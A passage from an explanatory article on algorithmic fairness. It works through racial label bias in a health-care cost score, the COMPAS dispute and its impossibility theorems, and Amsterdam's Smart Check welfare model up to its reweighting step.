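| Actual cost this year | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| Enrolled | Yes | No |

The model predicts both costs perfectly, but only patient A gets extra help. Because patient B misses most appointments, B would have to become much sicker to cost $10,000. If Black patients are more often in B's position, those above the cutoff will be sicker on average than the white patients above it.

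At the hospital, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was $1,144 between patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which could reflect late treatment.

A simple comparison of average spending would have hidden this. Black patients cost more on average, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for white patients, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2.

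The study doesn't establish why Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Poverty can keep even insured people from seeing a doctor if they lack transportation or child care. Discrimination and distrust may also contribute. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned to a Black doctor rather than a white one.

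The problem extends beyond one hospital. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) found a similar bias in models trained on national survey data to predict high medical expenses.

### Why an audit against cost would have passed the score

Let *R* be a patient's score, *C* the cost of their care and *H* their number of chronic conditions. E stands for an average. A score is calibrated for cost, or for health, if the matching equation holds at every score:

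cost: E[*C* | *R*, Black] = E[*C* | *R*, white]

health: E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, white]

The score came close to meeting the first condition. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score would have passed a fairness audit that checked its predictions only against cost. But if Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, a score that predicts cost accurately for both groups must understate how ill Black patients are.

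Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cutoff. White patients were therefore selected at about 0.63 times the rate of Black patients, and an auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have suspected bias against white patients.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that cost would have passed the usual checks on whether a measure is valid, because it is reliable and well measured, and that the model would have passed too.

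The researchers could see the harm only because they had measured patients' health separately from the costs the model predicted. For example, a blood test for kidney function doesn't depend on what an insurer paid for the patient's care. Few outsiders have medical records, billing data and a commercial model's scores for the same people.

The developer was better placed to find the gap, and evidently had enough information to do so, because it later repeated the analysis on its own data. But the industry judged these scores by how well they predicted cost, and the Society of Actuaries used that standard when it evaluated the ten most widely used tools.

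### Training the model on a different target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race as an input. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model ranked in roughly the top 3%, using data held back from training.

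| Target | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of total costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the patients selected. The new group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending but 40% more of the chronic conditions. Changing the target also mattered in the simulated tax audits, where it reversed the racial gap.

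Cost is a defensible target if the program exists to save money, which the researchers accept is part of its purpose. But they say these programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care. A hospital that wants to prevent crises should care about avoidable costs. The patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions had nearly as much avoidable cost as those selected by the model trained on total cost. Compared with the total-cost model, the model trained on avoidable cost selected patients with more avoidable cost, and more of them were Black.

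### The developer's response

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the work on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build an improved version into a future release.

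The study didn't name the developer, but a news report archived by the AI Incident Database identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum called the researchers' conclusions "misleading." In a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, it said the researchers had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost." Optum also said the model was only one of many pieces of information used to select patients, and the archived report quotes it as calling the doctor's expertise the most important.

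New York's health commissioner and its financial regulator wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019, telling it to show that the product, Impact Pro, wasn't discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

Optum was right that the model was accurate, but predicting cost accurately produced the gap. The hospital's data also weakened the argument about doctors. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, although administrative rules also affected who could enroll.

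### Whether any measure of need is unbiased

Every available measure of need has its own bias. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed someone with diabetes. People who rarely see a doctor may have the disease without a diagnosis, and Black patients visit primary care doctors less often than white patients with similar health. Compared with a measure that also included blood test results, the model's predictions were too low for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

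This objection applies to the chronic conditions in the hospital's records, since many of them depend on a diagnosis. But if doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap in health was larger than the one the study found. Missed diagnoses are more of a problem for the proposed remedy, because a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate the needs of undiagnosed people.

Comparing a score with several measures gives some protection against errors in any one of them, particularly if their errors have different causes. In this study, the diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings all showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Measurement error could explain this only if several measures were separately wrong in the same direction. This check is harder in criminal justice, where arrests are a flawed measure of crime and researchers seldom have an independent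 one.

A model's inputs can also bias its predictions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used data released with the Obermeyer study to train simple and complex models to predict cost, then tested how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases. It concludes that when only a proxy for the real target is available, leaving out some inputs can make a score both fairer and more accurate. In the example of the two patients, a model that wasn't given last year's costs would have to rely on their illnesses and would score them alike.

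Correcting the target statistically is harder. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that the error rates of cost as a measure of illness differed substantially between patients in the program and those outside it. A correction based on one group could therefore be wrong for the other.

Illness also predicts imperfectly who would benefit. A patient with eight conditions might gain less from a nurse's help than a patient with four. Ideally, the score would predict how much the program would help each person, which researchers could estimate by offering places at random to some eligible patients. Obermeyer and colleagues instead adopt the industry's assumption that the people with the greatest needs benefit most.

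### Hospitals and regulators in 2025 and 2026

The study covers one product's scores from more than a decade ago, so we can't tell from it how biased today's products are. Hospitals still use scores for similar purposes. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals that 59% used AI to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care.

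More hospitals now say they check for bias. In 2023, 44% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*. Healthcare Dive, citing a government report, puts the figure at 74% for 2024. The two analyses may have counted evaluations differently. Neither percentage shows what the hospitals compared the predictions with, and a hospital that checked a cost score only against cost could still say it had tested for bias.

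Federal rules ban discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. Health care providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure traits such as race, sex or age, according to CustomsMobile's text of *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, current as of February 2026. This duty would have covered the 2019 score because it used age and sex. But a hospital that examined only how the score used those two inputs would have missed the racial gap, which arose because the score predicted cost instead of illness.

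Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, federally certified health record software has had to provide 31 facts about each predictive tool it offers, including its training data, known risks and test results. In October 2026, the federal office for health information technology dropped this requirement, effective December 28. It also dropped a requirement that developers manage the tools' risks. The office argued that clinicians rarely read the information and that compliance discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software.

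Those disclosures might not have exposed the problem with the 2019 score, since its test results on cost were good, but they would have given hospitals a reason to ask what the model predicted and how it had been tested. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (Runquist, 2026) offers sample contract clauses and a checklist for hospitals to use before buying a tool. It also notes that most of the evidence on racial bias in health care AI concerns Black patients, and that much less is known about other groups.

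## The COMPAS score and why fairness measures conflict

The health-care score was biased because its developer had trained it on the wrong target. The dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, was about how to measure fairness. Journalists and the company that sells the score looked at the same defendants and arrests but used different measures, so they disagreed about whether it was biased. Researchers then proved that almost no score could have satisfied both measures.

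### ProPublica's analysis of Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that the vendor, Northpointe, derived its scores from 137 questions and didn't disclose the calculations. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those questions concern defendants' needs and don't affect the risk score.

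Broward County, Florida, mainly used COMPAS to decide whether to release defendants before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of people assessed there in 2013 and 2014, then matched them to later arrests. It counted defendants as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending because the vendor's guide said supervision agencies take more interest in those scores.

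| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The false positive rate, the share of defendants with no new arrest who had received a high score, was 44.85% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.45% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of rearrested defendants who had received a low score, was 27.99% for Black defendants and 47.72% for white defendants. The score's mistakes were mostly too high for Black defendants and too low for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

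### The vendor's reply

Northpointe answered that a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both groups. The false discovery rate, the share of defendants with such a score who had no new arrest, was 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed this and found that COMPAS was also roughly calibrated, meaning that at each score from 1 to 10, police later arrested similar shares of Black and white defendants.

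Both sides described the data correctly. ProPublica divided the 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged by the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest. Northpointe's measure divides the same 805 by all 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged.

The gap remains with a higher cutoff, which some critics said ProPublica should have used. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10 as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rate was 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

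ProPublica did make one significant mistake in building its dataset. It dropped people with less than two years of records if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that this raised the rearrest rate in the data from about 36% to 45%. The extra reoffenders hardly affect the false positive rate, which covers only people with no new arrest, or the false negative rate, which covers only reoffenders. But they make a high score look more reliable than it was. If the error rates stayed the same, correcting the rearrest rate would raise the overall false discovery rate from 39% to about 48%.

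### An equation that links the measures

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates was no coincidence. Suppose a group has *N* people, and let *p* be its base rate. TPR is the true positive rate, the share of true cases that the score flags. FPR and FDR are the false positive and false discovery rates. The link between them comes from counting people:

1. The group contains *pN* true cases, and the score flags TPR × *pN* of them.
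2. Of all the people the score flags, a share FDR are mistakes and the rest are true cases. For every true case, there are therefore FDR/(1 − FDR) mistakes, which makes [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR × *pN* mistakes in all.
3. The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't have the outcome.

*N* cancels out, which leaves:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR

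Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and in each group a score has a false discovery rate of 40% and flags 70% of true cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 600 |
| True cases | 300 | 180 |
| True cases flagged (70%) | 210 | 126 |
| People wrongly flagged (40% of all those flagged) | 140 | 84 |
| People without the outcome | 300 | 420 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

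Group A has more true cases, so the score flags more people there, including more people who don't have the outcome. Group A also has fewer people without the outcome, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the term *p*/(1 − *p*) was 1.63 times as large for Black defendants. If the other two terms had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would also have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72%, compared with 52% of white reoffenders).

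### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova's theorem follows from the equation. If two groups have different base rates and a score has the same false discovery rate in both, it can't also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The exceptions usually given are equal base rates and perfect prediction, but the equation also allows a score that never flags anyone wrongly, even if it misses many true cases, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups.

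Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** Among the people in each group who receive a given score, the share with the outcome equals the score. For example, 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the outcome.
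- **Balance for the positive class:** People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** People who don't have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if the available information allows perfect prediction. The proof is short. Let *y* be the average score of people with the outcome and *x* the average score of people without it. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to its number of true cases, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. Rearranging gives:

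*x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

The two balance conditions require the average score of people with the outcome (*y*) and of people without it (*x*) to be the same in both groups. If the base rate (*p*) differs between the groups, calibrated scores can meet both conditions only if prediction is perfect, with *y* equal to 1 and *x* equal to 0. For example, if people with the outcome average 0.6 in both groups, people without it average 0.40 where the base rate is 50% but 0.17 where it is 30%. The theorem applies to human judgments of risk as well as to algorithms.

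This conflict is older than COMPAS. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, recount that researchers studying educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts by the 1970s. They also consider a third requirement, that scores have the same distribution in both groups, which would make selection rates equal at every cutoff. When base rates differ, any two of the three requirements conflict:

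- If a score has equal selection rates and equal error rates at every cutoff, it has no predictive value.
- If it has equal error rates at every cutoff and means the same thing in both groups, it must predict perfectly.
- No score can have equal selection rates at every cutoff and also mean the same thing in both groups.

Smola and Smola's main theorem shows that a model can pass any finite list of fairness tests and still fail another one, provided the groups' data differ in some way. However, almost any difference between the groups can count as a failure under the theorem, including ones that nobody would consider unfair. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of fairness, but it doesn't show that every model is unfair in a way that matters.

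An institution therefore has to decide which measures matter most, as Amsterdam did when it built a model to screen welfare applications.

### The case for equal error rates

The argument for equal error rates focuses on the people a score misclassifies. In Broward County, Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high score as white defendants who didn't reoffend, though they had done nothing more to deserve one. Their complaint stands even if high scores are equally reliable for both groups.

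Chouldechova connects this to punishment. Suppose a court gives everyone with a medium or high score a longer penalty than everyone with a low score. Among people who don't reoffend, the racial gap in the average penalty is then:

gap = (longer penalty − shorter penalty) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

If defendants rated high-risk served 12 months longer than those rated low-risk, then at Broward County's false positive rates, Black defendants who wouldn't reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who wouldn't.

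More serious criminal records explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offenses and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

The computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed a standard called equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) explains its main advantage over equal selection rates. If base rates differ, a model that predicted everyone's outcome perfectly would satisfy equalized odds but not equal selection rates.

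Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS lowered its false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate while keeping its false discovery rates equal, it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to set a different cutoff for each group and give up equal false discovery rates. But then a court would treat two defendants with the same score differently because of their race, which is disparate treatment.

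The best measure also depends on what a high score leads to. If it leads to a stricter penalty, the false positive rate captures the harm of a mistake. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, and in that case people wrongly rated as low risk lose out.

### The case for calibration

Calibration matters to anyone who acts on a score. If a 7 meant a 60% risk for white defendants and a 45% risk for Black defendants, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan therefore consider calibration crucial, although they don't say which of the three conditions to give up when they can't all be met.

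COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) found that fewer than half of the women in Broward County who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A judge who relied on the scores without accounting for sex would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

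Northpointe sold a version for women, but Broward County didn't use it. Wisconsin does use separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court approved this in *State v. Loomis* (2016) because it found that this makes predictions more accurate. Here too, giving a model access to a protected characteristic can make it fairer.

A calibrated score can still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants. It scores people only by neighborhood and ignores their income and credit history. If minority and white residents of the same neighborhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated. But the bank will turn away minority applicants with good credit who live in neighborhoods where many people default. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighborhoods. A developer could unintentionally produce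 the same result by leaving out information that would distinguish between applicants.

### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that an institution should estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can, using protected characteristics if they help, and then apply the same threshold to everyone. They reject both equal error rates and calibration as definitions of fairness.

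The threshold comes from weighing costs against benefits. Suppose detaining a defendant costs society *c*, preventing a crime is worth *b*, and the defendant's risk is *r*. Detention then has an average net benefit of *rb* − *c*, which is positive only if *r* is greater than *c*/*b*, whatever the defendant's race. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, a court should detain people whose risk is above 50%.

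Under this rule, error rates will usually differ between groups because infra-marginality distorts them, just as it distorts hit rates in police searches. Equalizing the rates can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In the first section's example, an agency investigated everyone who had a 60% chance of owing money and nobody who had a 20% chance. The false positive rate was 33% in group A and 11% in group B. To raise group B's rate to 33%, the agency would have to investigate 20 more people in that group who each have a 20% chance of owing money, and 16 of them would owe nothing. To lower group A's rate to 11%, it would have to ignore about 33 of the 50 people in that group who have a 60% chance of owing money.

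On this view, the impossibility theorems show that several flawed measures conflict, not that fair decisions are impossible. This is the most persuasive of the three positions when an institution can estimate risk well and a mistake does about the same harm whoever it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the harm may differ. For instance, if detaining Black defendants did more damage to their communities, that could justify a higher threshold for detaining them.

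Trying to make estimates as accurate as possible can also widen a disparity for very little gain in accuracy. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, studied Broward County defendants from 2013 to 2016 and found that adding data on their neighborhoods hardly improved predictions but substantially widened the gaps in risk scores and false positive rates by race and economic status. Unequal base rates make some conflict between the fairness measures unavoidable, but the size of the gaps also depends on which data developers put into the model.

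### Coming close on several measures at once

The theorems are about exact equality, which few institutions need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) instead allows the false positive, false negative and false discovery rates to each differ between groups by up to five percentage points. It counts the combinations of rates that satisfy all three limits and finds many when the groups' base rates are less than 20 points apart, especially when the base rates are near 50%.

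Broward County's base rates were 12 points apart. With those base rates, the equation allows a score with these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 37% | 42% |
| Reoffenders caught | 45% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 28% | 23.5% |

None of this score's gaps is larger than five points, while COMPAS's gap in false positive rates was 21 points. But this score would miss more than half of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% for COMPAS. A court might reasonably accept or reject that tradeoff.

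Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets. For a math exam in Ukraine, the base rates were 40% for rural students and 28% for urban students, and fair selections existed for sizes from 5% to 90% of all students. For a German exam, the base rates were 27% and 9%, and they found no fair selection. They also found none in a case where the base rates were closer together, at 11% and 4%. This is because the equation depends on the ratio of the two groups' values of *p*/(1 − *p*), and when base rates are low, a difference of a few points can make that ratio large.

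The researchers' program had data on everyone's outcome when it selected people. Their results therefore show that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it before the outcomes are known.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that a score can come close to meeting their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This doesn't contradict Bell and colleagues, because if an institution tolerates gaps of five points, a score can come close enough even when base rates differ considerably and prediction is well short of perfect.

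Another way around the theorems is to apply one fairness standard to the score and another to the decision. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar, who showed that a calibrated score can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates. A judge could then trust what each score means, and people who wouldn't reoffend would be equally likely to be detained in both groups. But Chouldechova's equation still applies to the decisions, so their false discovery rates would differ between the groups.

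### A fixed total of unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin, two of the researchers behind the study of tax audits, measured how much one kind of unfairness has to grow when another shrinks. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For a yes-or-no outcome such as rearrest, they prove that:

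error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

Error imbalance is a weighted average of how far scores differ between groups among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is a weighted average of how far outcomes differ between groups among people with the same score. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The last term is one group's share of the people with the outcome, minus its share of the people without it.

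In ProPublica's table, 62% of defendants with medium or high scores had a new arrest, compared with 32% of those with low scores. If those percentages serve as the predictions, the mean squared error is 0.226. Black defendants made up 66.3% of people with a new arrest and 54.7% of those without one, a difference of 0.116. Error imbalance and miscalibration total 0.226 × 0.116, or about 0.026, of which error imbalance accounts for 56% and miscalibration for 44%. The miscalibration arose because Black defendants had somewhat higher rearrest rates than white defendants with the same label, especially among those with low scores (35% compared with 29%).

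An adjustment that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for the other, and one that makes predictions worse increases total unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness software on the COMPAS data. The methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and they also increased the total. Because better predictions reduce the total, Elzayn and Goldin regard accuracy and fairness as complements, contrary to the common view that an institution has to sacrifice accuracy to be fair.

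Unfairness toward one group can cancel out unfairness toward the other in the total, so a total of zero doesn't prove that a score is fair. The equation also doesn't show which kind of unfairness is worse. Meike Zehlike and others developed a method in 2025 that lets an institution set its own priorities between calibration and balance, but someone still has to choose them.

The conflict can disappear when the outcome is an amount instead of a yes or no. In Elzayn and Goldin's example, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether a person is in the upper or lower half. It predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The score is then calibrated in both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same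 score, even though the groups' averages differ and the predictions are far from perfect. Real data would rarely be this neat, but the example shows that the theorems don't automatically apply to predictions of amounts, such as unpaid tax.

Improving one fairness measure can worsen another, so an audit that reports only one can hide the decline in the other. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which evaluates fairness corrections in eight domains, therefore reports gaps in both selection rates and error rates for each. It also warns against trying to avoid the theorems' limits by altering the data. Sariola and others (2026) resampled hiring data to make the base rates equal, and the usual measures then appeared to show parity. But when they used data from an audit study, they still found a disparity of about 10%.

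### Rearrest is not the same as reoffending

Both ProPublica and Northpointe relied on arrests, because nobody has a record of every crime. Chouldechova points out that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. Some defendants in the "no new arrest" rows of ProPublica's table probably committed another crime. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, every measure in the dispute could be wrong.

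Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half of those in the other. The rearrest rates will be 30% and 20%, so the groups will appear to have different base rates. A score calibrated for rearrest will rate the first group as riskier even though both reoffend equally often. This is label bias, the same problem as in the health-care score. A single threshold doesn't solve it either, because it applies to the risk of rearrest rather than the risk of reoffending.

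Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this objection and see no easy solution. They note that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offenses, especially minor ones such as drug use. Researchers often use arrests for violent crime instead, because they think this bias is smaller there. ProPublica also tested COMPAS's separate score for violent crime and found a similar pattern. The false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, while the false discovery rates were close, at 79% and 83%. Uneven policing of minor offenses is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. About four in five defendants whom the score flagged for violence had no new arrest for a violent crime within two years, a problem that comparing the two groups would miss.

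## Amsterdam's welfare model and the bias that appeared after testing

Amsterdam chose a way to measure fairness before it put its welfare model to use, whereas journalists and the vendor of COMPAS began arguing about how to measure that tool's fairness when US courts were already using it. In 2019 the city began designing its model, Smart Check, to screen applications for welfare benefits, and it later tested the model for bias against migrants and other groups. The first version failed, but a corrected version passed. When the city tried the corrected version on new applications in 2023, bias appeared against different groups, and the city gave up the project.

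Dutch officials had reason to be careful. The national government had resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later found that a welfare model in Rotterdam gave higher risk scores to women and parents.

### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam caseworkers review every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators may request bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes, which can delay the first payment. More than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which resulted from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

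The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial screening. It hoped the model would flag fewer applications than caseworkers did, and that a larger share of the flagged applications would contain errors. The city projected that this would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see how much each input raised or lowered a score. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

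A flag couldn't lead directly to a rejection. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, one employee checked whether the flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations of people caseworkers had picked, so the data had the selective labels problem. The model learned to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy." The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, so the model could have learned the caseworkers' biases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that more than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

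### Approval and objections

The city's data protection officer, Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission, and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, wanted to stop it.

City staff presented the plan to the committee in the fall of 2021. In March 2022 the committee replied that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that using an algorithm was disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site that carries the city's account of the project, the committee also objected to using applicants' year of birth and to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms. The city removed age and some other inputs, then went ahead. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before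 the pilot.

### What the first test found

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check used neither, so the gaps must have come through its other inputs.

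Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for the first model that compare applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

By three of these measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse than Dutch applicants. It flagged more of them, wrongly flagged a larger share of the group, and was much more likely to flag those whose applications were in order. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants (40%) than for non-Dutch applicants (33%).

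The figures also reveal the two groups' base rates. If *p* is the share of a group's applications that are worth investigating, then:

wrongly flagged share = false positive rate × (1 − *p*)

For non-Dutch applicants, 1 − *p* is 17.68 divided by 43.88, or about 40%, so the base rate *p* is about 60%. For Dutch applicants, 13.70 divided by 25.86 gives 53%, so the base rate is about 47%. Because the base rates differ, the conflict between fairness measures that Chouldechova proved applies here too.

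These base rates come from officials' judgments of whether an application was worth investigating. The difference may be real, or officials may have judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly. Either way, 60% and 47% are probably far higher than the true rates among ordinary applicants, since caseworkers flagged so few people.

### Why the city chose the wrongly flagged share

The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all the people in each group. It reasoned that an unnecessary investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear the same burden of mistakes. It rejected the false discovery rate because it measures how efficiently the model finds problems rather than the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

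The chosen measure is also more practical because, unlike the false positive rate, it requires checking only the applications that the model flagged, as long as the city knows the size of each group.

The weakness of the wrongly flagged share is that its denominator includes people whose applications do need investigating. Suppose the city had cut this share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants. At the base rates above, applicants with nothing wrong would still have faced a 34% chance of a flag if they were non-Dutch and 26% if they were Dutch. The two measures would nearly agree if few applications in either group needed investigating, because almost everyone would then be at risk of a wrongful flag.

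Neither measure can establish whether the model discriminates in the legal sense. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Research Report on Algorithms and Discrimination, 2026), which Hilde Weerts wrote for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, observes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure where fairness measures overlap with the legal test. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* summarizes the report's conclusion that a fairness measure can show the size of a difference, but not whether there is a good reason for it, which population to compare against, or what happens to the people who lose out.

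### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to remove the bias by giving some training cases more influence than others, a technique called reweighting. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases not worth investigating, it did the opposite.

Suppose the training data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 40 of the Western applications and 60 of the non-Western ones. The weights below would even out this difference.

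| | Western applicants | Non-Western applicants |
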